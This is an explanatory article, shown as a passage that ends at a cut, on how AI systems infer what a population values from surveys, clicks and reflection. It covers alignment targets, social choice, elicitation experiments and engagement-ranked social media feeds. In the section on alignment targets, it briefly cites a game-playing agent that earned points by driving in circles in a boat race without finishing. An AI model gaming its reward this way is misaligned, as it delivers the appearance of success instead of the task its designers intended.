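# How an AI system can infer what a population values from statements, choices and reflection

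## What does it mean to learn what a group of people values?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. In value learning, which is part of that research, engineers have the system infer those values from evidence such as survey answers, ratings, purchases, clicks and conversations, instead of writing the values down by hand. A recommender system that picks the next video does a narrow version of this, and so does a chatbot trained on raters' comparisons between pairs of answers. Evidence from a single person is often inconsistent. A system that serves a town, or every user of a product, also has to act for many people who disagree.

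### Preferences, values and three kinds of evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent may be one person or a collective. Economists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. Real people can violate both conditions. Someone may have no ranking of two options because she has not thought about them yet, and a little thought would lead her to only one possible ranking. In other cases, thought could lead to any of several rankings, or to none.

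*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "she prefers X" can mean that she is disposed to choose X, that she likes X more, or that she judges X better all things considered. A smoker may be disposed to light the next cigarette even though he no longer enjoys it and judges that he would be better off without it.

A value is something a person thinks matters and would give as a reason for a preference, such as honesty, health, beauty, or knowing what the council does with her taxes. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people construct their preferences from such reasons, and a system that records only the preferences will have trouble with options it has never seen. For example, a record that a reader picked one article over another is little help with a new kind of article unless the system also has some information about why she made that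 choice. Values can also be hard to compare on a single scale. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no ranking of the two, but a system that gives each option a single score will rank them anyway.

Evidence about what people want comes in three kinds.

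- A **stated preference** is what a person says she wants, in a survey, rating, instruction or interview.
- A **revealed preference** is what an observer takes a person to want because of what she chooses or does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether. Economists have largely not followed him that far, so a choice usually counts as evidence of a preference and not as the preference itself.
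- A **reflective preference** is what a person endorses after information, time and thought, whether she actually went through that reflection or somebody else imagines it for her.

Terms for the last of these vary. The textbook section *Preferences*, from AI Safety Book, uses "idealized preferences" for those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. *How are preferences revealed?*, by the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), contrasts revealed preferences with "normative" ones, meaning a person's actual interests. That is a different idea, since a person can think hard and still endorse something bad for her.

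A person's behaviour, stated views and considered views can all differ. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving record would travel fast, while one that gave her a questionnaire about how she thinks she should drive would save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and Baum grants each some claim to her "true" view. In an invented extension of his example, she spends an evening with the fuel figures for her own trips and her family calendar, then decides that she wants the slow setting except on the two evenings a week when she collects her son from training. Her fast driving might be mere habit, her questionnaire answer might be partly about looking good, and her considered view might have been different had someone shown her other figures.

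### What a system could aim at

Deciding what to align a system with is a separate question from deciding what evidence to use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things designers could align a system with. The first two columns below paraphrase his list, and the third applies each item to the environmentalist's car.

| Target | What the system does | What the car does |
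|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Takes "as fast as possible" literally, red lights included |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Drives briskly but legally, since that is what she meant |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour reveals that she prefers | Goes fast, as she always has |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Goes at the speed she would pick if she knew the fuel figures |
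| Interests or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Goes at the speed that is best for her health and safety, whatever she thinks of it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Also counts the people who live beside the road |

Gabriel reaches each item on the list by finding fault with the one above it. A system that obeys instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened with King Midas and with the game-playing agent that racked up points in a boat race by driving in circles and never finished. Following intentions fixes that, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and a fast system will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention. Behaviour can be observed all the time, but it doesn't show what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies,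 and people choose things that harm them. Some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and some are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A person who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little, and a system that satisfies her preferences would then help keep her deprived.

Informed preferences remove errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. But the designer must apply a filter to what people actually do, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. The filter also doesn't remove every bad aim, because a fully informed and consistent person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are a better guide here, and Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core of well-being than about what reason requires. Yet theft may be in my interest even though I am not entitled to steal. Gabriel settles on values, or more exactly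 on principles that let a person direct the AI within moral limits. This leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them.

In the terms defined above, instructions and expressed intentions draw on stated preferences, and Gabriel's informed preferences are reflective preferences that somebody imagines on the person's behalf. Interests are different because a system can pursue a person's interests even when they conflict with everything she says, does and concludes after thought.

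A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, still treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets that serve different purposes. But according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts rely heavily on preferences. For example, they give users what their clicks suggest they want, even though a person may click on a link without benefiting from it.

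In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how narrow the research is. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and kept 94 after dropping those that used "value alignment" only in passing. Two of the researchers then read each paper against a list of thirteen questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, although 90% treat values as measurable. In 82%, preferences stand in for values, while 9% start from principles. No specific group of people whose values the system should follow is named in 91% of the papers.

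These percentages deserve some caution. On whether a paper defines value at all, the raters agreed 75.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.221 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The reported overall agreement is around 85%, but the figures in the paper's own table average about 70%. The raters did better on preferences versus principles, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.467, so the 82% is more reliable. However, the sampling method probably raised that figure. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and a search among papers that cite them was likely to find a lot of preference learning. The audit is decent evidence that the highly cited work on training from human feedback mostly treats "values" as another word for preferences, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

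"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the four starting papers, says that its procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Few papers in the sample are that explicit about whose preferences they used.

### Whose views, measured how, combined how

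Gabriel's list deals mainly with one person and one system. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research generally has the same focus, and adds that a society has to agree collectively on the principles if some people are not simply to impose their views on others. Baum argues that a system can't just work out what society as a whole thinks and act on that, because society has many aggregate views, and which one the system arrives at depends on three decisions.

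**Standing** is the decision about whose views count. If an autonomous car learns only from its occupants, people outside the car have no say in how much it pollutes. Baum cites a study in which the car's programming changed energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Elections deny standing to children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity. The same question arises for future generations and animals, which are even more numerous.

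**Measurement** is the decision about how to find out what each of those people thinks. It affects what we conclude about the fast-driving environmentalist, and also about how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. A review of 41 studies found discount rates ranging from minus 6%, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Some of the spread comes from what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how they measured the rate.

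**Aggregation** is deciding how to combine individual views into one that the system can act on. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so people who talked to it a lot had more influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum suggests that one vote per person might have worked better, but warns that equal votes can let a majority oppress a minority.

Baum argues that the designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because the decisions determine how the system would find anything out. A group can vote on who gets to vote, but some people must already have the vote to do so. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The argument seems right about the starting point, but it does not show that everything depends on it, since a process can revise its own membership later, as those electorates did.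 Baum uses the argument to weaken the case for social choice over building in a moral view from the start. But he concedes that collecting people's views reduces how much the designers impose their own, though not to zero.

Many developers decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them without saying so. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that work on value alignment tends to rely on combining people's views, often implicitly or indirectly. A company that pools ratings from its contractors has chosen to count the contractors' values, to measure those values by the ratings, and to combine the ratings in whatever way its training procedure does. These decisions also create opportunities for manipulation. Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers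 attempts to change the society whose values are being combined, through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide.

### A town chooses its feed

In an invented example, a town has a social media feed with one setting for everybody, which can favour angry political posts (A), local reporting (R) or friends' posts (F). The designers have decided that 100 residents have standing and that each contributes one ranking. They have measured each resident's ranking in three ways. The first ranking comes from what the resident clicks on, the second from a survey, and the third from what the resident endorses after discussing the matter with neighbours.

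| Ranking, best first | By clicks | By survey | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, F | 81 | 51 | 31 |
| R, A, F | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| R, F, A | 19 | 49 | 49 |
| Residents | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns correspond to revealed, stated and reflective preferences, and the last column records preferences after actual reflection. On the simplest reading of the counts, thirty residents click on angry posts the most but rank them last in a survey. Twenty others rank angry posts first in the survey, then move local reporting above them after discussion.

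The table does not record reasons, so a resident who reads angry posts to keep an eye on local politics looks the same as one who cannot stop scrolling. It also does not record how strongly anyone feels, or how the angry posts affect the people they are about, some of whom may live in the next town and have no standing. The designers still need a rule that turns a column of rankings into one setting for the feed, and sensible rules can produce different settings from the same column.

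## How well do people's statements report what they want?

For the survey column in the town's table, residents ranked three kinds of post, but a survey can also collect much that a click history doesn't contain. A resident could explain that she wants local reporting because she votes in council elections and has no other way to follow the council. She could set a limit, such as no accident footage after nine at night, that applies even on evenings when she would have clicked on it. She could also say how the feed should handle something it has never carried, such as AI-generated videos of the mayor.

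People can describe what they want as precisely as they like, whereas a handful of choices usually fits several different preferences, as *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) points out. But they have to think of everything that matters. In the paper's example, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she didn't rule out because it didn't occur to her. People may also answer differently when nothing depends on the answer, when the format of the question changes, or when they are asked again a week later.

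### Putting a preference into words

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, compared telling an AI agent what you want with showing it what you chose. In early 2026 they had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where a lottery is a set of cash prizes, each with its own probability. Each person then wrote a prompt describing how they like to choose, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received only the choices and the other only the prompt, and both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new, similar pairs. People had a reason to write a useful prompt because their bonus payments could depend on either agent's picks.

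The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices and the agent with the prompt predicted 71%. The gap is statistically solid (p < 0.001). Ellis and Huang also tried other kinds of information:

| What the predictor received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
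| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, fitted with a standard economic model of risk-taking | 75% |

An agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the prompt raised accuracy by about six percentage points and the choices by about nine. Two choices were enough to match the prompt, but only if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose common quirks in how people treat risk. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, were not enough.

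Claude's prompts did about as well as the raw choices, so the relevant information can be put into text. People's own prompts mostly left it out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude's did, while Claude's used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to articulate their preferences. That is probably part of the explanation, but some participants may have just wanted to finish. They could move on after only 60 seconds, and we can't tell from a short prompt whether its writer was stuck or bored.

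The prompts did worst for people whose choices followed no simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives her a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and many people then switch to the $40. (The prizes are made up, but the probabilities match one of the experiment's sets.) This switch violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. If winning nothing has utility 0 and u(30) > 0.8 × u(40), then 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so she should stay with the $30. For each additional reversal of this general type in a person's first 13 choices, the prompt agent's accuracy was 4.1 points lower and the choice agent's was 2.6 points lower. The two agents did about equally well among people with no reversals. One possible reason is that people who treat probabilities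 in an unusual way have more to explain.

People weren't good at telling which agent was more accurate for them. The choice agent was more accurate for 46% of people and the prompt agent for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When each person picked one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). That comparison covered only about 200 people, so the test may have missed a slight ability. Most people did pick the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations.

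The main results held when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. They also tested agents that had both the prompt and the choices. Where the two sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A developer who supplies both kinds of evidence without a rule for conflicts leaves it to the model which to follow.

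Three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13 per person. Lotteries are also unusually simple to have preferences about, because they differ only in money and odds, affect nobody else, and involve nothing like honesty or privacy to weigh against the payout. The new pairs closely resembled the old ones, so the experiment didn't test the unfamiliar cases in which a stated reason should help most.

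The benchmark is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about values. Ellis and Huang scored both agents by whether they predicted further choices. If someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and then gets nervous and takes the safe option, her prompt is counted as wrong, though she might say that the prompt was right and the choice was a lapse. Any test scored this way marks a statement down if it describes how the person wants to choose instead of how she usually does. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear where statements and choices diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to immediate rewards or wants to look good. Their experiment shows that the prompts people write are mediocre predictors of their own gambling, but it provides little evidence about whether people misreport what matters to them.

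Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, used how much people liked the result as their benchmark instead. They recruited 400 American users of Twitter/X and had each describe a feed they would like. About half then wrote a second description with a list of things to consider, including the feed's purpose and what to avoid. The others answered questions from an interviewer built on GPT-5, which asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the tone and other qualities of the posts. A system turned each description into a feed drawn from up to 20,000 real posts on Bluesky, another social network. Each participant saw their two feeds side by side in random order.

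Of the people who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the first feed, which was based on their initial description, and 23% had no preference. They approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% in the first. The list of things to consider made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. People seem to have needed specific questions. One person who had asked for sports news got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which leagues to cover and learned that they wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was.

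In an earlier version of the study, with 102 people, participants approved of more posts in the interview feed (67% against 60%) but split almost evenly on which feed they preferred overall (40% to 38%). Before running the larger study, Popowski and colleagues changed the interviewer's instructions and added a step in which people rated the importance of each answer, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from those changes and how much from having more participants. Even in the larger study, some people complained that the interview feed was repetitive. People can correctly describe the posts they like but forget to mention that they also want variety.

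The interview may also have changed what people wanted. Participants often adopted or even copied the interviewer's suggestions, and those who had done the interview rated posts from their original feed more harshly than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues think people partly construct their preferences during such a conversation. If so, the interview both measures preferences and prompts a little of the structured reflection that other researchers study directly. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether people would still like their more specific feeds a month later.

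### When nothing depends on the answer

Economists often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. When they can compare the answers with real payments, the hypothetical amounts tend to be higher, a gap called hypothetical bias. Respondents don't have to pay the amount they name, and a generous answer makes them look good. Someone who cares about the river may also name a large sum in the hope of getting it cleaned at other people's expense.

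When people exaggerate how much they would pay for some things more than for others, a system that takes their answers at face value can rank the options wrongly. If everyone exaggerated everything by the same proportion, the system could divide all the answers by a constant and still get the order right. But suppose a resident says she would pay £12 a month for an investigative local newspaper and £8 for a sports channel, when she would really pay £4 for the newspaper and £8 for the channel. The system would wrongly rank the newspaper first. A correction based on the average resident won't fix this unless she exaggerates in the average way.

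Hypothetical bias is unlikely to explain the weak prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment, because the prompts could affect people's pay. But researchers can't attach real consequences to every question. For example, they can't cause car crashes to check whether survey respondents meant what they said about crashes. A town that wants to know how its feed should handle a future emergency has the same problem, and a hypothetical question may provide the best evidence available. Real payments are also distorted, because they depend on how much money a person has as well as how much she cares.

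### What the question allows people to say

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) asked people which group of road users a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. Taken at face value, the answers suggested that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent taste for inequality came from the format, because someone who must choose between killing a man and killing a woman cannot say that the car should treat them equally. When Bigman and Gray added that option in several studies, many people chose it. The Moral Machine researchers accepted that how preferences are measured can affect the results, but maintained that policymakers should know what citizens prefer in these situations.

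A survey that offers only "save the man" and "save the woman" can show a majority preference that few respondents hold. Suppose that 90 out of 100 respondents think sex should make no difference, and the other ten want to favour women. If 50 of the 90 press "save the woman", perhaps from a faint inclination or because it seems more polite, the total is 60 to 40. A system trained on these answers would learn to favour women, although nine out of ten respondents reject that rule. The forced answers contain information about which way people lean when they can't choose equal treatment, but they shouldn't be used as evidence of what people would choose if equal treatment were an option.

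Adding a third button, "Treat them equally", helps, but its label is ambiguous. It could mean that the car ignores age and sex and saves the larger group, or that it gives every person the same chance of survival, whatever the size of the group. Respondents who press it may want different cars, and the designers would have to ask another question to find out.

The role a question gives respondents can also affect their answers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to act as designers of a recommendation system and arrange a news feed for an invented persona, in order to collect judgements about what should guide a feed rather than reports of personal taste. Participants then compared their feed with one built to maximise engagement. Someone might well fill her own feed with celebrity gossip but give a stranger serious news,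 and be sincere both times. A town with a single setting for everybody has some reason to ask residents to answer as designers, since each resident's answer affects the others, but it should not treat those answers as a record of what the residents enjoy reading.

### Asking the same question again

Most surveys ask each question once, so they don't show whether a respondent would give the same answer on another day. Two groups of researchers tested this with a moral question about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants read short descriptions of the patients, with details such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had been waiting. The researchers repeated some pairs in later sessions, changing the order of the patients and details so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

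In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between repeated pairs of options in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals changed their answers at most 1% of the time. On the controversial pairs in the larger study, people departed from their own more frequent answer 12% to 14% of the time. (The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, but no average listed for an individual pair is above about 14%.) Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the repeated pairs.

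Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. These rates cannot exceed 50%, because both research teams measured departures from whichever answer the person gave more often, so a 20% rate means answers were a good deal less stable than it may sound.

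Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer the same question inconsistently. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a confirmation window after each answer, and participants went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, participants also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. For one pair, the unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and the usual ones 9.1.

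The likelier explanation is that these were close calls. For each person, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight she gave to each detail, using a formula in which the log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B equal a weighted sum of the differences between them:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ βⱼ (Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

Here Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the patients' values on detail j, such as years of life gained, and βⱼ is the weight the person gives that detail. When the sum is near zero, the person finds the patients about equally deserving, and the formula predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either one. Answers to the controversial pairs were less stable the closer the sum was to zero (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the sum's distance from zero). A change of mind about a close decision need not worry a system's designers much, because if the person thinks either patient would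 be a reasonable choice, a system that picks either one is not far wrong by her standards.

But some people also seemed to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. The overall effect was weak (a correlation of −0.12), but people differed greatly. One group of 153 had both unstable answers and unstable models. Prediction models trained for each individual had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on average for this group than for the 147 people who were stable in both respects. The study covered at most two weeks, so it can't show how much people's moral views change over years.

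Other participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they might have been tired and stopped reading everything, or that practice might have taught them what they thought was important. A system should probably use the earlier answers if they were tired and the later ones if they had learned something. The answers look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. That would help if a person can say why she stopped caring about the waiting list, but less if she can't explain the change or makes up an explanation because a researcher asked for one.

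## What do people's choices show about what they want?

Clicks, purchases and viewing times avoid some of the problems with surveys. People make these choices in real situations, with their own time or money at stake, and they don't have to put anything into words or remember to mention a limit. But to infer a preference from a click, an observer has to make the revealed-preference assumption, which is that a person prefers the option she picks to the others she could have had.

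The assumption requires consistent choices. If a person picks X when she could have had Y, she must not pick Y on another occasion when she could have had X, unless she likes the two equally. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, and two choices are enough to break it. Suppose the town's feed shows a resident an angry political post and a local report on Monday, and she opens the angry post. On Tuesday it shows her another of each, along with a friend's photos, and she opens the local report. Monday's choice implies that she ranks angry posts above local reports, and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both.

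An observer can keep the assumption by describing the options in more detail. Perhaps Tuesday was the day before a council election, and a local report just before an election is a different option from one in an ordinary week. But with enough detail, no two choices involve the same options, so no behaviour could count as inconsistent. The condition therefore rules nothing out until somebody decides which differences matter.

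Consistent choices can still be a poor guide to what a person wants. Someone who eats potato chips whenever they are within reach is consistent, but she may wish she ate fewer.

### When impulse keeps a session going

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, though she hopes he will move it. They then model a social media platform in the host's position. Its owners care only about their users' welfare but can observe only how long each session lasts. Anything that goes wrong in the model therefore comes from how the owners interpret behaviour, not from a profit motive.

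The user in the model has a reflective self, who thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. She sees posts one at a time, and three numbers describe them:

- **v** is the average value of a post to the reflective self. The same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, so each post brings her a net gain of v − 1.
- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her.
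- **p** is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post before the reflective self can stop her. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − 1 from each. After that, impulse carries the user through another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of these costs her 1, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts of the session together gives:

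Expected utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if her expected utility would be negative, in which case both numbers are zero. The table shows the results for v = 2.

| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Moreishness (p) | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 posts |
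| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 9 posts |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 posts |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 11 posts |

Suppose the platform starts with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. If its engineers change the content so that p rises to 0.8, sessions grow from 6 posts to 9, but the user's utility drops from 4 to 1. If they raise q to 0.9 instead, sessions grow to 11 posts and her utility rises to 9. Engineers who look only at session length would count both changes as successes.

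As they raise p, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where the average session is ten posts and the user's utility is zero. Any further increase makes her quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this with heavy users who suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

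More data on session lengths would not help the engineers. The length formula can be rewritten as 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which stays the same if p and q are swapped. The full distribution of session lengths also stays the same. If v = 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has an expected utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 has an expected utility of 2. Both users' sessions average six posts and have the same distribution of lengths. Their decisions to visit are more informative, because in the model only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Real people also open apps out of habit, so counting visits would only partly solve the problem.

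Moreish content can be good for the user, since a post that grabs her may also be a better post. Suppose q = 0.8 and v = 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average session lengthens from 5 posts to 6, 9 and 14, while her utility rises from 5 to 6.5, then falls to 5 and 0.5. Engineers who maximise session length would make her better off at first and then worse off, and they couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

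The same uncertainty affects features meant to help users. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as a post with low value and low moreishness that leaves the user's appetite for content intact. In the extreme case, v and p are 0 and q is 1. In a feed with v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, replacing one post in five with such a reminder raises utility from 1 to about 2 and shortens the average session from nine items to about eight. If p is 0.1 instead, the same reminders lower utility from about 4.9 to 3.7. So a designer has to know how moreish the content is to tell whether reminders would help.

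All these utilities belong to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones and that impulse interferes with them. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, and came to more than 1 per post, the extra posts would make longer sessions better for the user. No record of what the user did could show whether that enjoyment should count.

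*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations that matched what people actually wanted with recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. These later judgements favour people's ideal preferences, although asking people whether their time was well spent encourages them to answer reflectively.

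The basic model also does not easily explain some of the evidence that motivated it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped using social media and some of them appeared happier. In the model, a user would never visit if she expected it to make her worse off, so taking the platform away could not make her better off. Real users may underestimate how long they will stay.

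### What Twitter's ranking favoured in 2023

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten ways a user might engage with a tweet, such as replying to it, sharing it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. Under the revealed-preference assumption, this means that users preferred the ranked feed.

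In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked this against what users said. In February 2023 they had 806 American users install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

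The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. But the comparison alone can't show that the algorithm exploits impulses, because users might want to see the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow. The question about each tweet addresses that possibility.

Milli and colleagues reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary from one tweet to another. Compared with the newest tweets, the tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Users also felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

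The answers about what users wanted to see were more mixed. Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the newest tweets overall (0.06 SD), but rated its political picks lower (0.18 SD). So engagement and stated preferences differed modestly on politics. The researchers had also expected the algorithm's picks to make users happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but users reported more of all four emotions. The increase in happiness is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm only makes people miserable.

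The study covered the first ten tweets in each feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

### Likes and replies on X

A newer study of X (formerly Twitter) compared its feed with users' general values instead of their opinions of single posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured how important each user considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from each user's feed.

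For each user, the researchers calculated the correlation between the order of her own values and the order of values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Users' own values compared with the values in... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
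| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts, and liked and reposted posts, that broadly matched their values. From those accounts' posts, the algorithm then picked ones that leaned slightly against these values. It promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

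Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of users' engagement, but in the ranking code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. People often reply to a post because they object to it. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts she objects to, and she may reply to those too.

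The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and they have little data on replies. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 events from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those events were replies, there were only about 65. The evidence for a mismatch between users' values and the algorithm's picks is stronger, at least for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation between the two was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

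A mismatch between people's values and those expressed in their feeds is also weaker evidence than it may seem that they dislike their feeds. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are arguing about, and she may be glad to have read a post that expresses a value she rejects.

X may have changed its algorithm since then. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said X had since given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post comes from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The article includes no independent figures. If he is right, X greatly improved its guesses about what users want by changing how it interprets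 one kind of behaviour.

A like and an angry reply are both choices that count as engagement, but they support very different conclusions. A system that learns from them needs an error model for each, which is an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The 27-fold weight on replies amounted to a crude assumption that a reply signals far more interest than a like. In this study, likes and reposts were better evidence of people's values, but the only way to show that was to compare these choices with what people said about their values.

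### Would a feed built on stated preferences be narrower?

If engagement is misleading, a platform could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this using the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed.

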